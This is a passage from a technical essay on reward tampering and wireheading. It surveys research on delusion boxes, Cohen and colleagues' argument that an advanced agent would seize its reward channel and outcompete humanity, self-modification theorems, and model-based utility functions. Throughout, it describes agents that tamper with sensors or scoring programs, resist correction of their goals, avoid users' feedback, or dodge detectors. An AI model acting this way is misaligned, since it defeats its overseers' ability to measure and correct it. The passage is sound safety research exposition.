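A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because it has to replace its observations to benefit from the box and then cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent needs to keep its code intact too, but that alone does not bring it knowledge, so it does not reduce to a survival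 agent.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. They establish the equivalence for the simple case and for an optimal agent that already knows its environment. They then suggest, plausibly, that it holds for real reward agents "under reasonable circumstances" and that learning agents should approach it in the limit, but this has yet to be proved.

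A survival agent does not necessarily become bold either. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent believes the deletion is likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it cannot find out whether the danger has passed.

The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this amounts to a chance of entering a state that the agent never leaves and in which its reward is always 0.

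An agent that expects a reward of 1 for each of 100 steps will avoid death, which brings 0. But if its designers subtract 2 from every reward, staying alive brings a total of −100, so the agent will seek death. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour if it collects the same number of rewards whatever it does, but it can if the agent can stop collecting them. Martin and colleagues show that such a change can turn an agent from suicidal to dogmatically self-preserving. Ring and Orseau's survival result therefore relies on rewards between 0 and 1, with 0 for an agent that has lost its code.

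### Two accounts of where reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent would discover for itself that it can control its reward.

The main example starts with a magic box that displays a perfect measure of how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. As The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. The agent therefore has two accounts of where reward comes from. On the *distal* account, reward is the number on the box, which is far from the agent in the chain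 of causes. On the *proximal* account, it is the number that reaches the camera.

Ordinary experience can't settle the question. Both accounts predict every past reward equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay where they started:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid h)}{P(\text{distal}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}.$$

If the agent begins at 1 to 99 against the proximal account, it will still be at 1 to 99 after a million rewards.

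The agent can test which account of its reward is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, contrary to what the distal account predicts, so the agent drops that account and plans to control what the camera sees. Its inference is correct, because the number it received did come from the camera.

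In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview about the paper, Cohen avoids the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a better specification would help, even though the magic box already measures the right thing.

Whether the experiment is worth its cost depends on the agent's beliefs and on how far ahead it plans. Let p be its probability for the proximal account, g the extra reward per step that it would gain by controlling the camera, N the number of steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. Roughly, the test is worthwhile if

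$$p\,g\,N>c.$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step and risks one step's reward on the test, so that g is 0.4 and c is 0.6. If p is 1%, the test is worth running only if the agent cares about more than 150 steps. If p is one in a billion, the agent must care about more than 1.5 billion steps. For an agent that cares about only its next five rewards, the test is worth running only if p is above 30%.

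### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the paper's assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
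3. The agent is unlikely to start with a strong bias against the proximal account.
4. An experiment to separate the two accounts is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

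The first four assumptions imply that the agent will interfere with its reward. The last two concern how far it will go. Once the camera shows a 1, the agent can gain only by making it more likely that the camera will keep showing a 1. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that it would compete with humanity for all usable energy and win. The incentive is the same as in Ring and Orseau's survival result, except that the agent protects the camera and its surroundings instead of its own code.

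The argument for interference depends mainly on the second, third and fourth assumptions, which Cohen's estimates suggest are also the most doubtful. Cohen considers very advanced agents run by people who make no effort to violate the assumptions, and errs on the side of optimism. Cohen gives a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35%, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%. Each of the other assumptions is given at most a 15% chance of failing for at least 10% of the agents.

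### Objections and replies

Critics of the first assumption argue that trained systems do not aim at reward at all. The assumption is easiest to defend for an agent that keeps meeting new tasks. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns points.

The third assumption fails for some agents. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler account than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Suppose the agent weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, and the proximal account takes 100 more bits than the distal one. With the rewards above, the test is then worthwhile only if the agent plans at least about $2\times10^{30}$ steps ahead. If the difference is only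 20 bits, the figure is about 1.6 million steps.

Cohen replies that agents doing useful work in the real world will need to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal account takes little extra modelling. This seems right for a general-purpose assistant or robot. The argument therefore applies less to narrow systems, even ones that are superhuman at their tasks.

An interviewer asks whether designers could cover the camera a few times during training and mark the resulting rewards as false. Cohen answers that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal account, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button that marks it as false. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal account too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this approach could work.

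The fourth assumption fails if the agent cares only about the near future, because an experiment then uses up a large share of the time that matters to it. Cohen considers giving the agent such a short horizon one of the more promising ways to make it safe, but an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour may be able to break the clock that ends the hour. The designers therefore need to consider how long it would take the agent to break the clock, not just to seize power. The assumption also fails if the agent knows that it will see no more rewards, since no experiment could then separate the two accounts.

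Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. This *pessimistic* agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. At least one such hypothesis is likely to predict disaster for a drastic new plan, so the agent avoids the plan even when trying it would provide valuable information. Rational agents therefore need not satisfy the second assumption, but Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

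Another objection is that the agent doesn't need to take over anything, because it could just change the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen accepts that it might do this, but points out that its operators would notice and shut it down. An agent that plans far ahead would foresee this and secure the computer first. If an intervention can raise the chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, the agent will make it. This reply depends heavily on the agent's planning horizon. An improvement that small is worth almost nothing to an agent that plans a day ahead, and precautions that take much less effort may be enough for it.

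The fifth assumption fails if designers can seal off the agent well enough. Cohen has proposed confining an agent in an enclosure with the person who gives it rewards. The agent can act only by displaying text, and it values only the rewards it receives before the person leaves. It might still deceive that person into rewarding false answers, so the design limits the damage from interference with the reward but does not prevent it. The drawback is that the outside world benefits only from what the person has understood.

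On the sixth, the interviewers suggest that other AI systems could stop an agent from taking over. Cohen replies that if those guards are reward maximisers too, the most capable agent can offer them maximal reward for ever in return for standing aside, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply is weak if the guards do not maximise reward or cannot trust the offer.

Designers might also try to detect interference before it happens. In the simple detector that Cohen's essay describes, operators never give a reward above 0.9 and watch for plans that the agent expects to earn more. Cohen considers it useful to shut the agent down and redesign it when the detector goes off. But if operators instead train the agent to avoid setting off the detector, the agent has an incentive to take control of its reward and set it to exactly 0.9.

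## How does a goal come to refer to its own measure?

Cohen's agents take control of the camera because their objective is the number they receive, whatever produces it. Designers can build such an objective while thinking only about the job. As long as nobody interferes, the scoring program reports a clean room roughly when the room is clean, so it hardly seems to matter whether the goal refers to the report or the room. Philosophers of language call a similar mistake confusing use and mention.

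### Use and mention

To *use* a word is to talk about something with it, and to *mention* a word is to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives an example of each. In "Jim went to Paris", the name stands for a man, and in "'Jim' has three letters", it stands for the name itself.

Quotation marks affect which inferences are valid. If Jim is the treasurer and Jim went to Paris, then the treasurer went to Paris, because two expressions for the same person are normally interchangeable. They are not interchangeable inside quotation marks. "Bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not, even though they mean the same thing. Philosophers call a context *opaque* when such a swap can turn a truth into a falsehood.

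Reports of what people believe are opaque too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong. She does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, because she doesn't know that he is Superman. The logician Gottlob Frege, who raised this kind of puzzle in 1892, held that a name inside a belief report refers to a way of representing someone rather than to the person. On that view, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to different things in reports of Lois's beliefs, so we shouldn't expect them to be interchangeable there.

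Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Quotation is not the Referent*, describes a program that reasons by the rule "equal terms can always be substituted". The program believes that 2 + 2 = 4. That statement and Fermat's Last Theorem both have the value "true", so the program substitutes one for the other and concludes that it believes Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, like subtracting 5 grams from 20 metres. The error arises because the program stores beliefs and the things they are about in the same form.

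Some readers of the essay objected that belief reports have little to do with mentioning words. When Lois looks for Superman, she is looking for a man, and replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" fails because she doesn't know they are the same person. The objection seems right as a point about language, but an engineer can draw the same lesson from both cases. Two expressions can refer to the same thing without being interchangeable everywhere, and swapping them in the statement of a goal can be a mistake.

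### From words to goals

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky applies the distinction to goals by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator computes what 2 + 3 is, and the other computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. The only correct answer to the first question is 5, but any number is a correct answer to the second, provided the calculator then displays it.

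Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, uses the distinction to explain wireheading. Suppose a designer puts the calculation of utility in a separate module. One agent maximises whatever "the function in the utility module" returns, and another maximises the specific function the designer put there. The two agents have the same objective until someone installs a different function. The phrase then refers to the replacement, so an agent whose goal contains the phrase can do better by installing a function that is easier to satisfy. An agent that maximises the original function gains nothing from this, because its goal still refers to the original function after the replacement.

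This phrase is a description, not a quotation. It identifies a function by its location, much as "the treasurer" identifies a person by their office. A painter who wants to please Jim has to paint something Jim likes, but a painter who wants to please whoever is treasurer can instead get someone less demanding appointed.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made the repair formal. Write $f_t$ for the scoring function in place at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the image that reaches it, so that the reward is $f_t(o_t)$. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, a reward agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

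$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a)\,\big[f_k(o_k)+\cdots+f_m(o_m)\big].$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, and the sum runs over the complete histories $h$ that might follow. Dewey's *observation-utility maximiser* instead applies a utility function $U$ to each predicted history:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a)\,U(h).$$

To make such an agent out of the robot, the designers can use the scoring program it has now to score every image it predicts:

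$$U(h)=f_k(o_k)+f_k(o_{k+1})+\cdots+f_k(o_m).$$

The observation-utility maximiser's formula differs from the reward agent's only in the subscripts. The reward agent predicts what future versions of the program will return, while the observation-utility maximiser runs the present version on the images it expects.

Suppose the cleaning robot can clean the room, cover its lens, or try to rewrite the scoring program so that it always returns 1, and that the rewrite succeeds with probability 0.99.

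| Action | What the camera then shows | Expected reward | Expected score from the present program | Expected utility for the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | A clean room with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the program | A dirty room | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens | The photograph | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The reward agent rewrites the program. The observation-utility maximiser also predicts that a rewritten program would return 1, but it does not use that number in its calculation. It runs the current program on the image it expects to see, which shows a dirty room, and gets 0.

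The robot still benefits from covering the lens, because the present program usually accepts the photograph. The repair has removed one way of interfering with the measurement, so the robot uses the next best one.

Dewey's definition allows a utility function that avoids this problem, because $U$ takes the whole history, including the agent's actions. Such a function could give 0 to any history in which the robot lifts a photograph to its lens. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, argue that a history-based function that avoids the problem exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably accomplishes the task. The function gives a reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. They admit that this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the rule could program it directly.

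This repair has several names in the literature. Everitt and colleagues call it *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal, but only after proving that the change is an improvement by its present goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) calls it *current utility optimisation* and builds it into a practical reinforcement-learning method.

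### When is self-modification harmless?

An agent that can rewrite its scoring program may also be able to rewrite the rest of itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when this ability is harmless in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but a guarantee for such an agent also covers agents that are less able to modify themselves.

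They compare three ways of valuing a plan. Let $u_t$ be the utility function at step $t$ and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The three values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
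\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{future policies}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The label under each expectation shows which policy is assumed to choose the later actions. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function, and calculates as if its present policy would still choose its actions after any modification. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policies it will actually have.

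Suppose the robot's lens is out of reach, the room gets dirty every night, and cleaning it succeeds with probability 0.8 each day. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans every day has a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Now suppose the robot could replace its utility function while cleaning today with one that gives 1 to every outcome. It would then have no reason to clean, so assume it never cleans again.

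| Agent | Value if it keeps its function | Value if it replaces its function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic robot makes the replacement, because 10 is the highest value any plan can have. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that installing a constant maximal function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. The ignorant robot expects to go on cleaning either way, so it is indifferent and might make the replacement by accident. The realistic robot foresees that only today's cleaning would count if it made the replacement, so it leaves its function alone.

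Their main theorem extends this to every modification open to a realistic agent. It assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depend on whether it has modified itself. Let $\pi_1$ be an initial policy that is optimal by the realistic value, and let $\pi_t$ be whatever policy the agent has by step $t$. Then for every history $h$ that the agent's own choices lead to,

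$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big),$$

where $Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}$ is the realistic value of an action by the original utility function. However often the agent has modified itself, its next action is exactly as good, by the original standard, as the one its original policy would have taken.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and could now install a policy that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so installing this policy has a lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it.

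The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. Designers also don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, which would be hard to do without ruling out useful changes. Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, a result that holds even for ignorant agents. This guarantee is weaker because an agent could follow a different optimal policy, whereas the newer theorem covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent.

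Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and could use it to set its utility to 1 for every position. A realistic program would not use the bug, because its future self would then play worse chess. But they note that this result doesn't stop the program from tampering with its sensors, for example by altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

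A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If its designers discover a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will resist the correction. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned more, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off any random exploration they built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

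### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. If such an agent can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step $t$ onwards can be as high as roughly

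$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, and 10 from step 67 onwards. Since 10 is the most any agent could earn, the guarantee no longer rules out any loss by then.

The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future, and it grows faster when the agent discounts more heavily. At the first step, a loss that begins at step 23 counts for only about a tenth of its size. A modification that causes a loss of 0.1 from then on therefore looks like a mistake of 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error.

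Wrong information is less dangerous than poor optimisation. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long the agent has been running. Bounded errors in its beliefs or discount factor don't grow over time either, because the agent has no reason to make changes that are worse by its own almost correct standard.

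These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would decline this far or this fast. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that people cannot correct it. Still, every practical system optimises imperfectly, so the theorem on harmless self-modification doesn't apply to real systems as it stands.

### The links from the room to the reward

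So far the robot has found two places to interfere, the scoring program and the lens. A *causal influence diagram* gives a way to look for the others. It shows the variables in a decision problem, with an arrow wherever one variable can directly affect another. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to analyse tampering. Without the shapes, a simplified one for the robot looks like this:

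$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
\text{room} & \longrightarrow & \text{image} & \longrightarrow & \text{reward}\\
 & & \uparrow & & \uparrow\\
 & & \text{lens} & & \text{scoring program}\\
 & & & & \uparrow\\
 & & & & \text{feedback}
\end{array}$$

The feedback consists of the owner's corrections, which the designers use to update the scoring program. The robot's action is another variable, with arrows to the room, the lens, the scoring program and the feedback.

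An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the quantity it maximises. The diagram helps rule such goals out, because influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its objective. For a reward agent, the room, the lens, the scoring program and the feedback all lie on such a path, but the designers wanted the agent to use only the path through the room.

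An arrow means that one variable can affect another, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. A missing path rules out an incentive, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of a situation in which a variable X affects the agent's utility. The diagram without an arrow from X to utility still counts as causal by an older definition, but it hides the agent's incentive to control X. Similarly, designers who forgot that the robot can reach its own lens would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the camera was safe.

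| What the robot changes | Example | Kind of interference | Does it pay for an agent that uses the present program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | Cleaning it | None; this is the task | Yes |
| The lens | Covering it with a photograph | Tampering with the input to the reward function | Yes |
| The scoring program | Making it always return 1 | Tampering with the reward function | No |
| The feedback | Keeping the owner's corrections from arriving | Feedback tampering, a form of tampering with the reward function | Sometimes |

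To distinguish tampering from other changes to the input, Everitt and colleagues look at how the image relates to the features that matter for the task, here the dirt. Turning the camera changes this relation within the range the designers expected, but the photograph takes it outside that range.

### Protecting the function or accepting corrections

Whether an agent benefits from interfering with feedback depends on how it predicts its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The installed reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but a user corrects it if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1.

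An ordinary reward maximiser uses the tiles to set both rewards to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A realistic agent has no reason to use the tiles, but it foresees that if the user corrected its reward function, it would stop collecting rocks, which its present function values. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. A third agent plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, so the prospect of correction doesn't affect its plans. It neither seeks nor avoids the user, gets corrected on its way, and then gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

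This third agent values its plans in the same way as the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper. The indifference was a danger in that paper because the agent might damage itself by accident, but here it keeps the agent open to correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

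The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent protects its function, even if nobody chose that outcome. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA estimates an action's value given how the agent will actually behave afterwards, and some versions may lead an agent to protect its function. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available actions afterwards, which may make it indifferent to changes in its function.

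These results hold only if the agent has no other use for its reward function. If others can inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A realistic agent might also tamper with its function to learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Evaluation by the present function solves what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading. Here the designers have a function that expresses what they want, and they need an agent that gains nothing by replacing it. The problem corresponds to the link from the scoring program to the reward in the diagram.

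The *hard problem* arises when the designers cannot write such a function down, for instance because they want the agent to satisfy a person. The goal then has to refer to something outside the agent, and the agent may be able to change what it refers to. An example in *Morality as Fixed Computation* shows why evaluation by the present function is not enough. Yudkowsky imagines an AI built to do what its programmer wants, with a utility function that gives

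- 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X,
- 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y,
- 0 if the programmer wants one thing and gets the other.

The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to obtain, while Y is easy to make. Even if the AI scores every future with this one function and never changes its own code, it will still alter the programmer to want Y and then make Y, because that future scores 60.

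Yudkowsky argues that patches do not help. If utility is capped, the AI still has a reason to make the programmer want something the AI is certain it can supply. A rule against changing the programmer in any way would stop the AI from talking to them, since conversation changes people.

One reader proposed holding the programmer's present wants fixed and letting the AI vary only what exists, which is the same repair applied one step further back. Then 20 units of X score 20 and any amount of Y scores 0, so the AI has no reason to change anyone's wants. But the AI would need to know those wants, and it can learn about them only from what the programmer says and does, which it can influence. Value learning, in which the agent treats the utility function as unknown, aims to protect this feedback.

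Another disadvantage of fixing people's wants at one moment, raised in the same discussion, is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. An AI that had taken its values from the slaveholders of 1800 and never updated them would have ignored every later argument against slavery.

Demski points out that the hard problem can return even when the utility function never changes, if the agent can't calculate it. Suppose the goal is whatever an ideal society would choose after long deliberation. No computer can simulate that society, so the agent must estimate its choice. If the imagined society would build a copy of the agent, and the copy could take control of the deliberation, then the agent's way of deciding would affect what the society chose. The agent might then adopt a policy that makes the society choose an easy goal. Demski's tentative answer is that an agent should ignore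 any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function.

The lens case is partly an example of the easy problem and partly of the hard one. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's world model instead of the image. This deals with the easy part, because it again applies the right function to the predicted outcome. The hard part is that no model of the world is perfect, so the robot's model may be fooled in ways that neither the robot nor its designers can recognise.

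## How can utility be computed from a learned world model?

If a robot covers its lens with a photograph of a clean office, its history contains that action as well as the images that followed, so a good model of the office would attribute the clean-looking image to the photograph. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy that relies on this history. The agent first infers from its history how the world works and what state the world is probably in. Its utility function then scores that state instead of the image.

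### Inferring a model and scoring its states

A world model here is a program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations. AIXI averages over all the deterministic programs that fit its history. Hibbard's agent keeps a single program, which may make random choices, and picks the one that its history makes most probable:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in history $h$ in response to the actions, and $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits.

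Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent chooses it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1s, the evidence favours the biased program by about 28 bits, so the agent would choose it even if it were 27 bits longer.

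The second step computes utility from the chosen program:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Each $z$ is one possible step-by-step record of the program's internal variables. A model of the office might have a variable for dirt on the floor and another for whatever is in front of the lens. These are *latent variables*, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. The function $u_{q_0}$ scores each record, and the agent weights each score by the record's probability given the history. When it plans, it does this for the histories it predicts.

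Bayes' rule gives each record a weight proportional to the probability that the program goes through the states in that record, given the actions, times the probability that those states produce the observations.

For example, suppose the robot's attempt to clean succeeds with probability 0.8, and its camera shows the room correctly 90% of the time. If the image looks clean, the utility of that history is the probability that the room is clean, which is 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. If the image looks dirty, the utility is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. If the robot has instead covered its lens and has not cleaned the floor, the image looks clean, but the utility is 0 because every record that fits the history has a dirty floor.

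### Why the agent keeps its sensors working

The robot no longer gains anything from the photograph, but it doesn't yet have a reason to keep its lens clear. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that a model-based agent has to keep observing because it needs accurate estimates of the state to maximise its utility. This is true only if what the agent observes can lead it to a better action. In the example above, the robot sees a clean-looking image with probability 0.74 and a dirty-looking one with probability 0.26. Its average utility over the two is 0.8, the same as it expected before looking.

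Hibbard's second example gives the agent such a choice. The world contains one hidden bit, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. A display shows the bit. At each step the agent predicts the bit's next value, and gets a utility of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can also set the display to any value, so it has a simple delusion box.

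With the box off, the agent can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is

$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5}{4}=0.875.$$

With the box permanently on, the agent has to guess every time, and its average utility falls to 0.5. It could make the display match every guess, and a utility function that compared guesses with the display would then give it 1 at every step. The model-based function wouldn't, because in the model the bit keeps changing regardless of what the display shows.

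However, one look at the display just after the bit changes tells the agent everything it can know about the next three steps, so it would lose nothing by turning the box on until the next change. The example therefore shows that the agent won't blind itself permanently, but it could still use the box between changes.

Hibbard's first example closes this gap. The world has three on-off variables that run through a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent's sensors show two of the variables, and its goal is to match its action to the third, which it never observes. According to Hibbard, it estimates that variable correctly on 99% of steps with the box off and on 50% with it on. Because a disturbance can come at any time, even one step with the box on slightly lowers the accuracy of its estimates.

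This example also shows how an agent could come to believe in something it never sees. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they cannot track the position in a cycle of seven. When the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes with its count intact. Something other than the sensor readings must store the position, and the shortest program that fits has a third variable for it. Similarly, a robot that removes the photograph and finds the same dirt on the floor has evidence that the dirt is separate from the image.

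To learn all this, the agent needs to explore before it pursues its goal. Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that rewards learning, and lets it switch to the permanent one when its predictions are accurate enough. In most real settings it would have to keep learning after that, perhaps by alternating between the two functions.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. In both examples, the agent's actions affect only its sensors and its score, never the hidden variables. The situation is more complicated for a robot that can change the hidden variables, for example by cleaning or damaging a room.

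### What the designer has to know

A model-based utility function refers to variables in a model that the agent may not have learned yet. The more a designer knows about the environment, the more of the function they can write beforehand.

If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can give the agent a finished model from the start, with a utility function over its variables. Designers of a self-driving car can similarly define utility over the variables in its model when they choose those variables themselves.

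The physical world is only partly known and too complex to program in advance, so the designer can write descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of its model. A description might contain text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health among its model's variables. In writing a description, the designer assumes that the world contains what it describes. If the agent finds no match in its model, or several, it either fails or has to keep searching.

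A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility function, because they have nothing to describe. A reward agent would still have a goal, because it needs only a number as input.

### When observing has no value

The argument for keeping the sensors working fails in a deterministic environment. Once an agent has an accurate model of such an environment and knows its state, it can calculate everything that will happen, so it no longer needs its sensors. Hibbard answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is stochastic, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

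The objection is somewhat less serious than it looks, because an agent whose model is perfect would still clean the room with its eyes shut. The agent is also indifferent to the box rather than attracted to it, unless observing has some disadvantage.

The danger comes from an agent that wrongly believes its model is perfect, which can happen even in a stochastic world. Suppose the training period in Hibbard's first example lasts only 100 steps. There is a 37% chance that no disturbance happens in that time, in which case the simplest program that fits the history is deterministic. Since the agent keeps only one program, it sees no further use for its sensors. If it turns the box on, perhaps by accident, it will not notice later disturbances. Its estimates will become no better than guesses, while its model still assigns them a probability of 1. Longer training makes this mistake very unlikely,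 but rarer disturbances would require even longer training.

### Utility functions that endorse delusion

An agent that computes utility from the state of the world may still tamper with its sensors, because the sensors are part of that state. Everitt and Hutter make this precise by splitting a state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$ and a delusion $d$. The inner state contains the room and everything else of interest. The delusion is a function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent receives, so it describes the condition of the sensors.

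If the utility function depends only on the inner state, interfering with the sensors cannot raise an action's expected utility unless it also improves the inner state. But a utility function may also have the form

$$u(\check s,d)=d\big(u'(\check s)\big),$$

where $u'$ is some ordinary measure of how good the inner state is. This function takes a world state and returns a number, as a utility function should, and an agent could compute it from a model. It is highest when $d$ turns everything into the maximum, so the agent will arrange exactly that. For the cleaning robot, the equivalent mistake would be a utility function that scores the state of the *image* in the model instead of the state of the *floor*.

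The designer therefore has to know which variables in the model describe the floor and which describe the camera, even if the model is a neural network.

Small mistakes of this kind do limited damage. If the condition of the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most ε, the agent will give up at most ε of inner utility to delude itself, compared with any plan that leaves the sensors alone. For example, a robot whose utility function gives 1 for a clean floor and mistakenly adds 0.05 for a clean-looking image would still clean the floor, and would then cover the lens if it could.

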